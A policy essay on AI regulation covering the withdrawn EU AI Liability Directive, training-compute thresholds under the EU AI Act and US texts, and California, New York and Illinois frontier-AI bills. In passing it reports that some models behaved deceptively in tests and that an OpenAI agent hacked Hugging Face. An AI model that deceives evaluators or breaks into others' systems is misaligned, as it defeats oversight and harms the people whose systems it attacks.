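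For physical injuries, the redundancy argument is fairly good. The pedestrian the delivery robot knocked down could sue the manufacturer for the broken hip, and for the laptop unless it was used only for work. The pedestrian would still have to prove a defect, but a court can presume one if it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

The accountant has no claim under that law. As Verfassungsblog explains, it covers personal injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss or violations of personality rights. It also excludes damage to commercial property, and manufacturers can avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. The law generally doesn't make users liable for careless use of a sound product either, such as when an employer ignores the instructions for its hiring system. All these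 cases fall back on national fault rules, where the AI Liability Directive would have helped.

Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that victims of AI discrimination can still sue under national law and that outcomes do not usually differ much between countries. That may be right about cases that reach judgment, but it does little to help victims who cannot get the evidence they need to bring a case.

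Officials designed the directive and the product law as a pair in 2022 because the product law did not cover fault. They could still reasonably have believed that the two overlapped too much. That overlap explains why the directive seemed less urgent after 2024, but not why the Commission was still updating its text in July 2024, when lawmakers had already agreed on the product law.

### Lobbyists, simplification and a speech in Paris

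On 29 January 2025, 13 days before the Commission announced the directive's withdrawal, twelve industry associations asked for it to be withdrawn. Their letter, *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025), came from groups that included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, the technology association CCIA Europe and MedTech Europe. They argued that the product law should be tried out first, that the directive would discourage investment, and that withdrawing it would fit the Commission's plans for simpler regulation. They also claimed that the Parliament's research service had confirmed there was no evidence of a clear legal gap. But according to the letter's own footnote, the researchers had found only that the Commission's impact assessment was unclear about how the directive would interact with other laws.

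The timing suggests that the letter may have mattered. An undated draft of the annexes, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), still listed the directive as pending, so somebody moved it to the withdrawal list late. LexisNexis attributes the move to pressure from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, while Voss blamed industry lobbyists. However, no available document connects the letter to Virkkunen's decision. The draft also already included a warning that officials would add more files to the withdrawal list, so the directive may have been under threat before the associations wrote. Supporters were slower to organise. Civil society groups sent their joint letter, *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), on 7 April, and even they conceded that the proposal could be improved.

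The Commission also increasingly wanted what lobbyists were asking for. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission took office that December and made simplifying regulation a priority. In April 2025, Virkkunen told MEPs that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules (Euronews, 2025).

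This is a fairly clear framing shift, because in 2022 the Commission had presented the directive as a simplification. It said that one set of rules on proof would spare companies from dealing with 27 different ones and add an estimated €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. By 2025 it treated the same rules as a burden. The change in language came before the withdrawal, and the same president led both Commissions. Virkkunen also made a substantive argument, that countries would have applied the directive in different ways. The directive would have let them keep their own definitions of fault and adopt rules more generous to victims, so the savings for business would probably have been smaller than the Commission had hoped.

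The Commission's official reason for dropping the directive was that it foresaw no agreement. Maroš Šefčovič, who presented the work programme, said that some of the proposals had been stuck for many years, but this one was only 28 months old, and lawmakers had spent most of that time waiting for the AI Act. The forecast was still plausible, given governments' indifference and the later vote in the Internal Market Committee. The Commission's simplification drive gave it a reason to look for laws to drop, and a proposal that no chamber had voted for was easy to drop. Lobbying probably helped put it on the list.

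The US vice president, JD Vance, is a less likely cause. On 11 February he told the AI Action Summit in Paris that regulation should foster AI "rather than strangle it" (eWeek, 2025). The Commission published its work programme that same evening, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*. That left only a few hours for the speech to change a document that all the commissioners have to approve, and the industry letter and the draft opinion against the directive were already weeks old. Private American pressure could have started earlier. Tiemo Wölken, a German social democrat, suspected such pressure because von der Leyen had met Vance at the summit, and he sued the Commission for its internal documents (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*).

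The Commission does not seem to have proposed a successor in 2026. Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, had asked it to include an updated directive in its digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The package it presented in November 2025 contained no such rules, and in April 2026 the European Parliament's history of the file still ended with the withdrawal. The accountant would have to rely on national law and could not yet cite the AI Act's data-quality rules as the standard the developer had failed to meet, because the Act's high-risk duties were postponed.

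## Training-compute thresholds as the trigger for rules

Liability law takes effect only after an AI system has hurt somebody. Officials who want to act earlier have to decide which models deserve attention before anyone knows what those models can do. Since 2023 they have often decided by training compute, placing extra duties on developers that use more than a set number of calculations to train a model.

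Two US federal measures with compute thresholds, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and his administration's AI Diffusion rule, no longer apply. The EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act still contain compute thresholds, but governments have reduced the thresholds' role. Both laws use them to select models for scrutiny, and much of what follows depends on other facts.

### Why regulators count arithmetic

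A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Around 2020 researchers found that prediction errors fall quite regularly as developers use more compute for training. These patterns, called scaling laws, make compute a rough guide to capability, because models that predict better are usually better at coding, writing and other tasks, including some dangerous ones.

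Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that no other measure was as practical for triggering rules. A company can easily estimate a model's compute before training it, and the cloud firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Because high compute is expensive, a threshold mostly spares small companies. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the rules will generally end up with a weaker model. Testing for dangerous abilities would reveal more about risk, but it can't be done before the model is trained.

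The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross its threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research centre, estimated that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The Commission can therefore hear about a model very early, but it can't learn much about the risks at that stage.

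### The sum for a model with 405 billion parameters

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. That gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

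This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the 10^26 in the American texts. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have crossed the EU threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the American one after 41 trillion. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to handle long texts. According to Erben and colleagues, a detailed calculation that includes it gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more.

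An inspector can check the answer against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the training run, and the share of top speed achieved, which is usually between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of top speed, they would have needed about 67 days, which is within the two to four months that large training runs typically last. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. An error of that size would not change Llama's position, but a developer that honestly reported 7 × 10^24 FLOP might be above the EU's threshold.

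### Four clauses and what became of them

| Text | Compute threshold | What crossing it triggers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Repealed in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | 10^26 | Export controls on the model | Rescinded in May 2025 |
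| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 | Status as a "frontier model" | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model above the threshold. The companies had to describe how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The 10^26 figure was to apply only until the department wrote its own technical definition.

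The order also covered large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the main criterion as more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of full speed, so the two thresholds were consistent.

As late as December 2024, no known model had crossed the main threshold, according to Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Until then, the order had applied only to models that companies were still training or planning.

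The order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help somebody design a pathogen even if it was trained with far less computing. ESM3, a protein model, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times that threshold but a tenth of the EU's. None of the other three texts has a separate biological threshold, so this part of the order did disappear.

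A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, an export regulation that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. A smaller part of the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, explain that these "controlled models" had their own requirements, including licences for exporting the weights of closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

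CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, recounts that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its uses, and that lawmakers added compute thresholds for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. Under Article 51 of the final Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

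The Commission can correct the threshold's mistakes in both directions. A developer may argue that a model above the line is less capable than its compute suggests, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law-firm note, says the developer bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues it should do with the protein model. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which requires no new law, though the Parliament or the Council can block it.

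In July 2025, only months after Washington had dropped both of its thresholds, the Commission added a second compute figure. Its guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the clearest example of compute's demotion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original text used spending on compute to decide which developers were "large" and so had the heaviest duties. The amendment replaced that test with annual revenue above $500 million and also cut the fines. A frontier model is still defined as one trained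 with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 has the same two tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about the model when it releases it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It does not have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk or send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. With $600 million in revenue, it would have to do those two things as well. If it had stopped training at 9 × 10^25 operations and had no other large model, it would have no duties under the Act, whatever its revenue.

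Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford to comply, which is one of the purposes for which Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the world's most capable models without counting as large.

### What the election ended

The two federal thresholds ended for political reasons. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, two months before OpenAI released o1, the model that made people doubt whether training compute would keep tracking capability. When Trump repealed the order on his first day in office, he also repealed dozens of Biden's other orders. Technical criticism may have made the thresholds easier to give up, but most of it came after the Republicans had promised the repeal.

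The Diffusion rule is a slightly less clear example, because the new administration kept it for almost four months. During that time, Nvidia, other chip makers and governments in the less favoured tiers lobbied against it, mainly over chip sales. When the Commerce Department rescinded the rule, it cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with other countries. The 10^26 threshold was a small part of a rule that the new government disliked for other reasons, so it could be dropped without anyone finding fault with the threshold itself.

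The executive order and the Diffusion rule were both easy to remove because of their weak legal form. Revoking the order took only a president's signature. Export rules are exempt from the usual notice-and-comment process, so the Commerce Department could drop the Diffusion rule almost as fast as the previous administration had issued it.

New York's amendment brought its law into line with California's, which already used the same two tests. An election doesn't explain the change, because the same governor signed both versions of the law. Technical change doesn't explain it well either, because legislators who had stopped trusting compute as a measure would be unlikely to keep 10^26 as the entry test. Technical change has been the main pressure on a threshold only in the EU, and the threshold there is still in place.

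### Thinking longer instead of training more

Training-compute thresholds rest on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. Reasoning models such as o1 weakened that assumption, because they give better answers when they use more computing on each answer. None of the four texts sets a threshold for inference compute, the computing used to run a finished model.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) estimated how extra inference compute could affect the thresholds. He used a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by 10 helps about as much as multiplying training compute by 5. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, is given 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference compute, it should perform as if it had been trained with 625 (5^4) times as much compute. That is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which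 Ord rounds up to 10^27. The studies behind the rule allow a wide range, so the answer could be anywhere from 10^26, which is ten times the EU's threshold, to 10^28.

Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop benefiting from more compute beyond a certain point. It is also expensive, because the cost recurs with every answer. But those limits on useful compute were already rising when Ord wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, and Ord thought the company's deep research tool might already outperform a system trained with 10^26 FLOP.

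Counting inference in the threshold would be awkward because the same model could be above the line for a customer who pays for hours of reasoning and below it for one who wants a quick reply. Regulators would then be judging uses rather than models. As a possible fix, Ord suggested a lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. He conceded that this would sacrifice much of the simplicity that made thresholds attractive.

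Some inference counts toward a model's training compute under EU law. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes computing that developers use to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic training data. If companies mainly use long reasoning to produce better training material, the EU's total will include much of that computing. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought it unnecessary to count anything after the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. The technology moved so quickly that a year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default all computing that directly contributes to changing a released model's parameters.

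Pistillo and Villalobos raised a related worry that developers could stay under a threshold by building on existing models or by shifting compute from training to inference. They recommended that regulators adjust their compute totals to account for this.

A developer can also fall below a compute threshold without trying to avoid any rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count toward training compute, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 with comparatively little further training, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding. One of the best reasoning models in the world had therefore used about a third of the compute needed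 to reach the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of that needed to reach the American one.

By September 2026 the literature had become more critical of training-compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, calls the idea that training compute determines capability false at the frontier. That seems right if "determines" is taken strictly, but a threshold needs only a decent correlation between compute and capability. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for identifying models that may need a closer look.

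### Too many models above the line

The thresholds also catch more models every year. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and 2 were above 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast the numbers for the end of 2028. They projected the world's total AI computing, with median growth of about 4.1 times a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

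| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models the EU regulates could differ from these forecasts. Some models will never be sold in Europe, and some image or video generators may not count as general-purpose, but companies that modify other developers' models could add to the total. Even short-range forecasts vary too widely to be much help in deciding how many evaluators to hire. For dates between August 2025 and August 2026, the projections in Erben and colleagues' paper range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

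Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 staff in July 2026. If the median forecast is right and the unit does not grow, there will be more than four models for each staff member by the end of 2028. The unit would then have to read most developers' reports without testing the models itself.

Answering the complaint about DeepSeek would mean lowering the threshold to catch capable models that fall below it, while answering the complaint about numbers would mean raising it to exclude unremarkable ones. The right choice depends on the threshold's purpose. A regulator who wants to find every model with a certain dangerous ability has to keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and will end up with a very long list, whereas one who wants to examine the newest and strongest models has to keep raising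 it. The AI Act's definition supports the second purpose, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones rather than with a fixed level of danger.

A moving threshold would suit that purpose better than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. At recent growth rates of four to five times a year, the threshold would rise tenfold every 17 to 20 months. Developers would find it harder to plan, however, because a competitor's training run could change their obligations. The rule could also stop covering a model that can still help someone make a weapon, just because a larger one has come out.

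### The case for a crude filter

Much of the criticism is weaker if a threshold is used only to decide which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute this way, as an "initial filter" through which officials would learn which models exist and companies would be required to study the risks. Tests of the model itself, rather than its training compute, would then determine which safeguards the company had to adopt. They allowed for precautions based on compute alone, provided that a company could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

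Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute was an unreliable proxy for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds. Hooker has turned out to be right about how quickly they would become outdated. But better measures, such as capability tests, are still hard to apply before a model exists, and neither Ord nor Ansari proposes giving up thresholds entirely.

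A compute threshold is a crude filter, so rules that use one need a way to correct its errors. The EU's threshold is more outdated than New York's, but its rule is better designed because it allows such corrections. A developer whose model is wrongly covered faces extra paperwork and testing, but can contest the classification. Missing a dangerous model could be far more serious, so it matters that the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. New York's definition depends on the compute figure, so a model such as R1 would not count as a frontier model there, however capable it was.

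Both laws depend on developers to report their compute honestly. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check those reports. Erben and colleagues recommended that developers calculate the figure from both the model and the hardware to expose inconsistencies, and noted that there was no standard method for doing so. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models.

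### Should the EU raise its number?

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by the summer of 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists warning about the dangers of AI, was among the experts who also supported revising the figure, along with a mechanism for rebutting it. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules, and a delegated act would allow it to do so.

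Erben and colleagues then recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that the existing threshold would catch more models than there was capacity to handle, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. Under the higher threshold, Llama 3.1 405B would not be presumed to pose systemic risk.

The forecasts suggest that the reviews matter more than the initial increase. In April 2025, a threshold of 10^26 would have removed about 28 of the 30 models above the EU's line. By the end of 2028, on the median forecast, it would remove only about half of the models above that line. A single increase would help the Commission for a few years, but it would then face a similar problem.

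In an internal note in February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order was odd if the aim was to rely less on compute, because the Commission needs those criteria when the threshold misclassifies a model. By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although governments and experts had urged it to and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, saw a conflict between keeping the law current and keeping it predictable.

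The deadline passed without a change. The 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review explains. The general-purpose duties became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Days earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack probably made it harder to release dozens of models from scrutiny, but the Commission had already been hesitating for a year.

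In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force. If a developer repeated Meta's 2024 training run and released the model in Europe, the model would be presumed to match the best in the world. The developer would have to notify the Commission or persuade it that the presumption was wrong.

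## State bills that would have barred unsafe releases

A compute threshold determines which models regulators look at, but not whether developers may release them. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing any very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar ban in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, then about three months later signed an amendment that removed the ban. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

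### What California's legislature passed

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models that someone had made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The aim was to prevent "critical harm", which the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines as:

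- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Under the bill, a developer had to protect such a model against theft before training it, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would also have required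 annual independent audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

The ban was in addition to these duties. The developer could not release the model, or use it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The developer judged that risk itself and might have to defend its judgement in court. No official had to approve a release, so this was not licensing.

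Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a model and finds in its own tests that the model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. California's bill would have required the developer to keep the model in the laboratory unless it could reduce the risk to a reasonable level. If the developer released the model anyway, the state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release before anyone was hurt. If the release posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, or $15 million, and up to 30% for a later violation. If somebody used the virus in an attack, the state could have sued for damages as well.

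The bill would have held developers to a standard of reasonable care, not strict liability. A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether employees had followed it, how it compared with other companies' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

### What Wiener gave up in August

Wiener had already weakened the bill by then. On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, wrote to an Assembly committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It argued that safety research was too new for the state to prescribe methods. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy, the first in the industry, when applying it to a product. It wanted California to let companies write their own protocols, punish them for lying about those protocols, and hold them liable if a bad protocol contributed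 to a catastrophe.

Wiener announced his amendments to SB 1047 on 15 August 2024. Calvin listed them for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Several closely match Anthropic's requests. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, includes some requests that Wiener had refused.

| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 (2025) |
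|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished; an existing agency and a board took its main tasks | None |
| Penalties before any harm | Only for missing or false protocols, or imminent catastrophe | Mostly limited to imminent risk, but courts could order compliance | For missing or false documents, unreported incidents, or breaking one's own safety plan |
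| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Identity checks on big cloud customers | Delete | Kept | None |
| "Other" harms of similar severity | Delete | Kept | None |
| Quality of the safety protocol as a test of reasonable care | Add | Added | None |

Wiener also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. Others besides Anthropic benefited from the changes. Calvin says a rule on uniform pricing was dropped because startups and larger companies complained, and people who fine-tuned open models for less than $10 million gained a permanent exemption. In a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders". But he kept the ban and the audits,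 and made the state's rules for auditors binding.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the version it had proposed and the original. It thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. It still worried that auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care", a vague standard that might distract them from the main safety measures.

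### The arguments for and against

OpenAI (2024) opposed even the amended bill. It argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the relevant experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, had warned that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's technological lead. A coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024), a trade association, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

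Some of the most effective opponents were Democrats in Congress. Eight members from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, then wrote a letter about the amended text. They argued that the standards and tests the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. They also doubted that the bill would stop an attack, because someone in another state could publish a modified model that Californians could download. They thought it would be better to control the physical materials for weapons, and that legislators should deal first with harms already happening, such as scams and fake pornography.

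Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, publicly opposed the bill, and Bengio (2024) replied in Fortune that it was a "light touch and measured first step". Earlier, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it required no government permission and relied on companies to assess their own risks. They thought it absurd to expect large developers to leave California, the world's fifth-largest economy, over safety tests, and moving their headquarters would not exempt them, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state.

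Employees of leading AI companies also signed a statement supporting the bill, in which they argued that companies could feasibly test for severe harms. The signatories included xAI's head of legal, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Elon Musk, xAI's founder, also backed the bill. Most of the companies that took a position, however, opposed it.

The strongest objection was about tests. If experts do not agree on how to measure a risk, a developer cannot easily know whether it is unreasonable, and neither can a court. But courts routinely apply the standard of reasonable care to new technologies, and the bill gave them a starting point, which was to compare a developer with its peers. The worry that developers would leave the state seems weaker, since a company could escape the law only by giving up its Californian customers.

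### Newsom's reasons

The Senate approved the final text by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September.

His first reason was that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. He was right about the coverage. From 2027 officials could have revised the compute figure every year, but not the $100 million minimum. Yet he can't have considered the problem fatal, because the law he signed a year later also starts at 10^26 operations and applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

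Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", whether or not a model was used in high-risk settings. A developer would have had to write a protocol and pay for an audit even if its customers only drafted emails. But a model that drafts emails may also be able to explain how to make a virus, and the developer can't know in advance what every customer will ask. SB 53 doesn't distinguish between settings either.

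Newsom's demand for adaptability is harder to reconcile with the bill's text, which provided for annual reviews of protocols, annual guidance and annual updates to the compute threshold. His request for more evidence was better justified, for the reason Lofgren and Eshoo had given. Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to make changes.

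Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked Li and two other scholars, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise the state on AI. Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both campaigned for SB 1047, reviewed the group's draft, so Newsom may not have chosen Li to gain support for the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final version published in June, took no side on any bill.

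The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies, who know their models best, would publish what they know and outsiders would be able to check it. At the time companies published rather little. In a 2024 index of major developers, the average score for openness about reducing risks was 31%. The group also recommended whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It argued that legislators did not have to wait for harm to occur, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

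The evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the need for them. Some models had also behaved deceptively in tests. Bommasani and colleagues described these results as warnings rather than proof of immediate risk.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, which SB 1047 had also included. He added the transparency rules in July, after the report. The Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), so that vote is poor evidence that the transparency rules were uncontroversial. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

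The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees in safety roles who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

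The text no longer includes the ban, the audits, the shutdown capability or the duty of reasonable care. Legislators mention "due care" only in their opening findings, where they write that collective safety will depend partly on it.

SB 53 still bars some unsafe releases, however, because a developer can violate it by breaking its own plan. If the company with the virus-making model has promised in its plan to withhold such models, it could owe up to $1 million for releasing this one. If the plan doesn't include that promise, the release doesn't violate SB 53. A company can also change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

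### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after it became law. The version Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required them to have an independent audit every year. But she signed on the condition that legislators would amend the act in 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The March 2026 amendment defined large developers by revenue, removed the ban, the audit requirement and the whistleblower section, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

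New York's law differs from California's in keeping the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creating an office that can write further reporting rules. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the fees owed, according to Morrison Foerster. The requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not the safety of the model.

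Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as closely following the other two states' laws. The main addition is a yearly independent audit for developers with revenue above $500 million, which starts in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

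| Provision | SB 1047, passed 2024, vetoed | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 | Illinois SB 315, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Annual independent audit | From 2026 | No | Yes | No | From 2028 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Yes |
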